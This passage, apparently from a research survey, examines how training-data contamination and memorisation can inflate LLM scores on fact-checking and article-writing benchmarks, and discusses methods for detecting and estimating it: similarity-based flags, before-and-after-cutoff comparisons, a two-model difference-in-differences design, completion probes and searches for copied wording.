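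Part of this also applies to article writing. In both tasks, a model scores better by finding the facts that a human writer found, and a recent item can depend on old facts. But one old fact may be enough to settle a fact-check's verdict, while an article is scored on each fact separately. The size of the gain from memory on fact-checks is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on articles.

### Checking a claim from memory

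He and colleagues measured how much of the human fact-checkers' evidence a model could supply without searching:

1. The model wrote a fact-checking article from the claim alone, much as direct generation writes an article from a title.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-Mini, extracted the evidence from this article and from the human one as two lists of short statements.
3. Software paired statements from the two lists, using each statement at most once, in the way that gave the highest total similarity.
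4. It divided that total by the number of human statements.

With $n$ for the number of human statements and $f(g,h)$ for the similarity of a generated statement $g$ to a human statement $h$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(g,h)} f(g,h)$$

If the human article has two pieces of evidence and the model's best matches have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.75. If the model supplies only the first match, the score is 0.4. As with entity recall, extra statements don't lower the score.

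The researchers measured similarity with METEOR, which depends on shared words, and with two measures that compare meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if it scored at least 0.25 on METEOR and at least 0.6 on both of the others. They chose 0.6 because it agreed best with the labels two human annotators had given to 180 of the claims. At that threshold, the two meaning-based measures agreed with the annotators on 75.6% and 82.2% of those claims. This is only moderate support, because if the annotators had marked a fifth of the claims as contaminated, a measure that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 80% of the time.

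All 901 claims are newer than every stated cutoff (two of the six models have no stated cutoff), but the rule still flagged between 17.09% and 29.30% of them, depending on the model. One flagged claim, from 25 December 2025, is that an English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This happened in Scarborough in December 2022, and the BBC reported it at the time, so a model could recall it from its training data.

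Another claim, from November 2025, was that Barron Trump, a son of US President Donald Trump, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model can reject it using two older facts: he was born in March 2006, and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. These facts show only that he would be too young to serve. He could still have announced a run, but the human fact-checkers used the same argument.

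### Higher scores on flagged claims

He and colleagues then ran each model inside DEFAME, a fact-checking agent that searches the web, and compared its verdicts on flagged and unflagged claims. Their main score is *Macro-F1*. There are three possible verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. For verdict $k$, let $TP_k$ be the number of claims to which the system correctly gives that verdict, $FP_k$ the number to which it gives the verdict wrongly, and $FN_k$ the number that deserve the verdict but get another. Then

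$$F_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{Macro-F1} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + F_3}{3}$$

A rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Accuracy, the plain share of correct verdicts, gives every claim the same weight.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1: flagged / unflagged | Accuracy: flagged / unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 57.68 / 52.81 | 61.04 / 52.88 |
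| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 56.41 / 46.82 | 65.22 / 55.62 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 61.07 / 52.50 | 71.36 / 60.86 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 61.22 / 49.88 | 74.59 / 66.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 54.79 / 52.57 | 57.92 / 52.92 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.30% | 57.48 / 47.16 | 74.62 / 63.74 |

Every model had a higher Macro-F1 on its flagged claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest difference, at 11.34 points, while the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant.

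The effect on a benchmark's overall result is much smaller, because most claims are unflagged. Accuracy on the whole set exceeds accuracy on the unflagged claims by the flagged share times the accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged claims. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, that is 0.2009 × 7.78, or about 1.6 points. The largest difference is 3.2 points, for Qwen3.5-122B.

The leading model also changes, from Gemini 3.0 Flash on flagged claims to GPT-5.2 on unflagged ones, as measured by Macro-F1. He and colleagues conclude that contamination can distort rankings. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are within about 0.3 points of each other on the unflagged claims. Each model also has its own set of flagged claims, so the models are not compared on the same claims. When the flagged claims are dropped and models are ranked by accuracy, the top four stay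 in the same order and only the last two, which are almost level, swap places.

The researchers also compared all six models on the 154 claims that none of the measures flagged for any model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest Macro-F1 on these claims, at 55.93, followed by GPT-5.2 at 51.66. But only 19 of the claims have the verdict "supported". If a system got 8 of the 19 right and wrongly called 8 other claims supported, getting three more of the 19 right would raise its Macro-F1 by about 4 points, nearly all of DeepSeek's lead.

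### Memory or easier claims

Flagged claims may also be easier for reasons other than memory. The evidence about Barron Trump's age is well known, so a model that did not recall it would find it with one search. The flag covers recall of a particular event, general knowledge, and sound reasoning from old facts.

He and colleagues checked whether the two groups are comparable. All the claims come from the same sources and the same three months, which is an advantage over comparing old claims with new ones. The researchers also measured cosine similarity, which was 88.2% within the flagged group, 89.9% within the unflagged group and 87.9% between them. This suggests the groups are alike in topic and style, but they may still differ in difficulty. For example, a claim that a 40-year-old politician had announced a Senate run would look much like the one about Barron Trump, but checking it would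 require recent news.

The same two explanations could account for how the agents searched. Gemini 3.0 Pro switched to a different aspect of the topic 1.22 times per flagged claim, compared with 1.54 times per unflagged claim. Memory may have led it to the right evidence sooner, as *LiveBrowseComp* suggests for other search agents. The flagged claims may also have been easier, and so needed fewer switches.

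The results for GPT-4o-Mini are a stronger reason for doubt. Its stated cutoff is almost two years earlier than GPT-5.2's, yet the rule flagged more claims for it. If the flags mainly reflected what a model had recently read, GPT-5.2 should have had more. The similarity scores also start from a high baseline, as ROUGE-L does. The models averaged 53% to 60% on the two meaning-based measures for the new claims. On AVeriTeC, an older fact-checking test whose claims all date from October 2020 or earlier, they averaged 62% to 67%, only 6 to 11 points higher, although those claims had been available for five more years.

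The experiment is good evidence that new claims often rest on old facts, but much weaker evidence that memory is worth up to 11 points. The researchers' existing results could help show whether memory matters, by comparing claims flagged for Gemini 3.0 Flash but not for GPT-5.2 with claims flagged for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 should be larger in the first group if memory helps, and about the same in both if flagged claims are merely easier.

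### Scores before and after a cutoff

Most other researchers have compared test items by date, as Kenneweg and colleagues did with GPT-4 and three groups of Wikipedia articles. In *VERITAS* (2026), Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues scored models without search on 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter between the start of 2020 and early 2026. Each claim has a rating from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound), and a model's error is the average squared distance between its answers and the ratings. A model that always answered 0, for "not enough information", would have an error close to 1.

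On average, the error rose from roughly 0.6 before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The error also rose on text-only claims, so the increase isn't due only to newer claims including more videos, which are hard to check. The best evidence that memory is involved is that each model's error rose after its own cutoff. The cutoffs differ, and a general increase in difficulty would have affected all the models at once.

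The increase probably overstates what memory would add to an article, because models guess badly about news they haven't seen. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error without search was 1.21 on sound claims and 0.05 on false or misleading ones, so it apparently rejected much of the real news. A model writing an article can leave out what it doesn't know and lose only the credit for the missing facts. Search also removes much of the error on new claims, reducing Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.453 to 0.183.

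Several comparisons by date found no drop in accuracy on newer material. *LongSocialBench* (Xinyi Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions about long online discussions. The models averaged 43.6% on discussions from 2008 to 2018 and 44.9% on discussions from early 2026, and neither strong nor weak models did systematically better on the older material. Liu and colleagues accept that this can't rule out contamination. The old discussions come from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from memory. The models could also read each discussion while answering newly written questions, so they had little to gain from remembering the text, much less than a model that starts from a title.

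*Test of Time* (2025) also reports no consistent drop after the cutoffs, using synthesised mathematics and physics questions that cover 26 months. These questions require reasoning, so the result is also weak evidence about a task where remembering names and dates helps.

A small difference can be just as hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1's hit rate was 74.4% for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones, with a 95% interval of −5.3 to +8.5 points for the difference. According to the paper, even this wide interval doesn't put bounds on the effect of contamination, because the two groups also differ in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

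Old and new Wikipedia texts also differ in other ways. Researchers test methods for detecting training data on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts about events before and after certain models' cutoffs. *Leak It* (2026) found that surface features of the text are enough to tell the two groups apart, without using the model under test.

### Two models and two groups of articles

A tester can allow for such differences by adding a second model that has seen neither group. Suppose that model M's cutoff lies between two groups of articles and model N's cutoff is earlier than both. Their invented scores are:

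| Model | Older articles | Newer articles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 52 | 44 | 8 |
| N | 45 | 43 | 2 |

N's drop can't come from memory of the older articles, so it suggests that the newer ones are 2 points harder. The estimate of what memory adds to M's score on the older articles is the rest of M's drop:

$$(52 - 44) - (45 - 43) = 6$$

This is the method that economists call difference in differences, and it depends on several assumptions:

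- M had the chance to learn the content of the older articles in training, N did not, and neither model has seen the newer ones. If N has seen some of the older articles, the estimate is too low.
- Without memory, moving from the older articles to the newer ones would lower both models' scores by the same amount.
- Both models work with the same instructions, search tool and list of blocked sites, and at the same time.

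The second assumption is the most doubtful, though it is safer when the models are about equally good. Suppose N scored half as much, 22.5 and 21.5. Subtraction would then give 8 − 1, or 7 points. But if harder articles lower every score by the same proportion, M would have scored about 46 on the older articles without memory, and the answer would still be 6 points. With N's original scores, the two calculations agree almost exactly.

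*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes what can go wrong when this condition fails. The researchers grouped 69 models by whether their cutoffs came before or after the release of a mathematics test. The uncontaminated group contained only a few old, weak models, and the sign of the estimated effect depended on how they averaged it. They got a stable estimate only from a test released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where the two groups overlapped in ability.

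The tester needs a second model because telling M to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to research cited in *BioStudyBench* (2026). That paper lists the stated cutoffs of eight current models, which run from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen could serve as N and Claude as M in a comparison of articles created in late 2025 with articles created since the summer of 2026, if the two models' scores on the newer articles are close. Such tests expire quickly. Of the eight models, only Qwen has a stated cutoff earlier than all of He and colleagues' claims.

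The older group should again exclude articles from the last months before M's cutoff, which training data probably covers thinly, as Wu and colleagues also suggest. Even for earlier articles, a date before the cutoff means only that M could have read the page. *Reconstruction* (2026), a test of whether models can recover research ideas, so treats such dates as an upper limit on what a model might have seen. The 6 points are therefore an average over articles M remembers and articles it doesn't.

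They also cover everything M learned between the two cutoffs, including from news reports and Wikipedia pages. Knowledge common to both models largely cancels out, so this design can't measure how much older facts add, such as those about the banyan tree in Lahaina.

A sample of 100 articles per group is enough only for large effects. Both models write the same articles, so the tester can calculate M's lead over N on each one. Suppose that this lead varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the estimate is then

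$$\sqrt{\frac{12^2}{100} + \frac{12^2}{100}} \approx 1.7$$

and the 95% interval around 6 runs from about 2.7 to 9.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.8 points here. Detecting 1.5 points, the size of STORM's lead in entity recall on FreshWiki, would take about 1,000 articles in each group.

The tester can check the design by running it on two groups of articles that are newer than both models' cutoffs. Memory can't help with either group, so the estimate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the two models respond differently to the change of articles, and the main estimate is unreliable too.

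### Asking a model to complete the text

The two-model design gives only an average. Recall probes are meant to identify which texts a model has memorised, by giving it part of a text and checking whether it can produce the rest. Anand measured the errors of these probes on mathematics problems.

False positives depend heavily on how much text is left for the model to complete. When Anand supplied the first 60% of older problems, the probe flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of those with at most 8 words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. He also tested 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than all seven models in the test. Requiring an exact match produced no false positives on these when he supplied 40% or 60% of the text. At 80% it flagged 8.6%, because many of the problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n". Wikipedia's stock phrases could cause false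 positives in the same way, so a tester should ask for long passages that contain details specific to the subject.

Anand's remedy is to count a flag only if models from other families mostly fail on the same item. This reduced the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and for Olmo 3, an open model, from 8.0% to 1.6%. But the remedy can also discard correct flags. The rule from He and colleagues flagged both the walrus and Barron Trump for all six models, so comparing models would discard both flags. That would be right for Barron Trump, where a model can work out the answer, but wrong for the walrus, which all six had probably read about. Since nearly every model trains on Wikipedia, a tester checking whether a model has read certain articles should use comparison models whose cutoffs are earlier than those articles.

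Probes can also miss memorised material. Anand cites an experiment by Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2026) in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each problem in an older test and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek trained this model further to make a new one, which completed only 2.6% in Anand's test. The further training may have removed the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit of memorisation. Anand considers this consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it, and he recommends treating a negative probe result as weak evidence.

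### Searching for copied wording

A simpler check is to compare a model's ordinary answers with the original text. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from Wikipedia articles, news reports and short stories, and had 20 open models fill the gaps. Only 1,624 of 1,279,880 responses (0.13%) had a ROUGE similarity above 0.8 to the missing text, so the models rarely recited it. But this check also misses facts that a model remembers and puts in new words.

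Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that membership inference, which uses statistical signs to judge whether a model trained on a text, would give stronger guarantees. In practice it may not, because research that Anand cites found that such methods do little better than chance once researchers control for other differences between the texts a model trained on and those it didn't.

If the training data is public, a tester can search it for the article instead, as DeepMind did for RETRO's test chunks. Finding exact copies is now reliable. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a search tool that, in its developers' test, found the source document for 357 of 360 passages from three open collections. For the other three, which each occurred in more than ten documents, it found other copies.

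Deciding which matches count is harder. Singh and Kocyigit note that GPT-3's developers treated a test item as contaminated if it shared a single run of 8 to 13 tokens with the training data, while other researchers required more than 70% of an item's short sequences to match. The 12-word stock phrase at the start of the All-Ireland final page could make the whole page contaminated under the first rule, while an article could pass under the second even if a website had reprinted half of it.

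Finding a test passage in the training data also doesn't mean the model has memorised it. Anand searched a large web collection for passages from the older test. His probe flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of the 28 problems whose text he found there. It also flagged the model on 16 of the 163 problems whose text he found neither there nor in the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor. He could not search Olmo 3's own training data, so the comparison is approximate, but it shows no sign that copies led to recall.

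Testers who have identified the copied items usually remove them and see how far the score falls. With Wikipedia articles, the score could fall because the model remembered the removed pages or because their subjects were easier to research. Popular subjects probably have the most copies of their Wikipedia pages online, and also the most news reports and other sources for a search to find.
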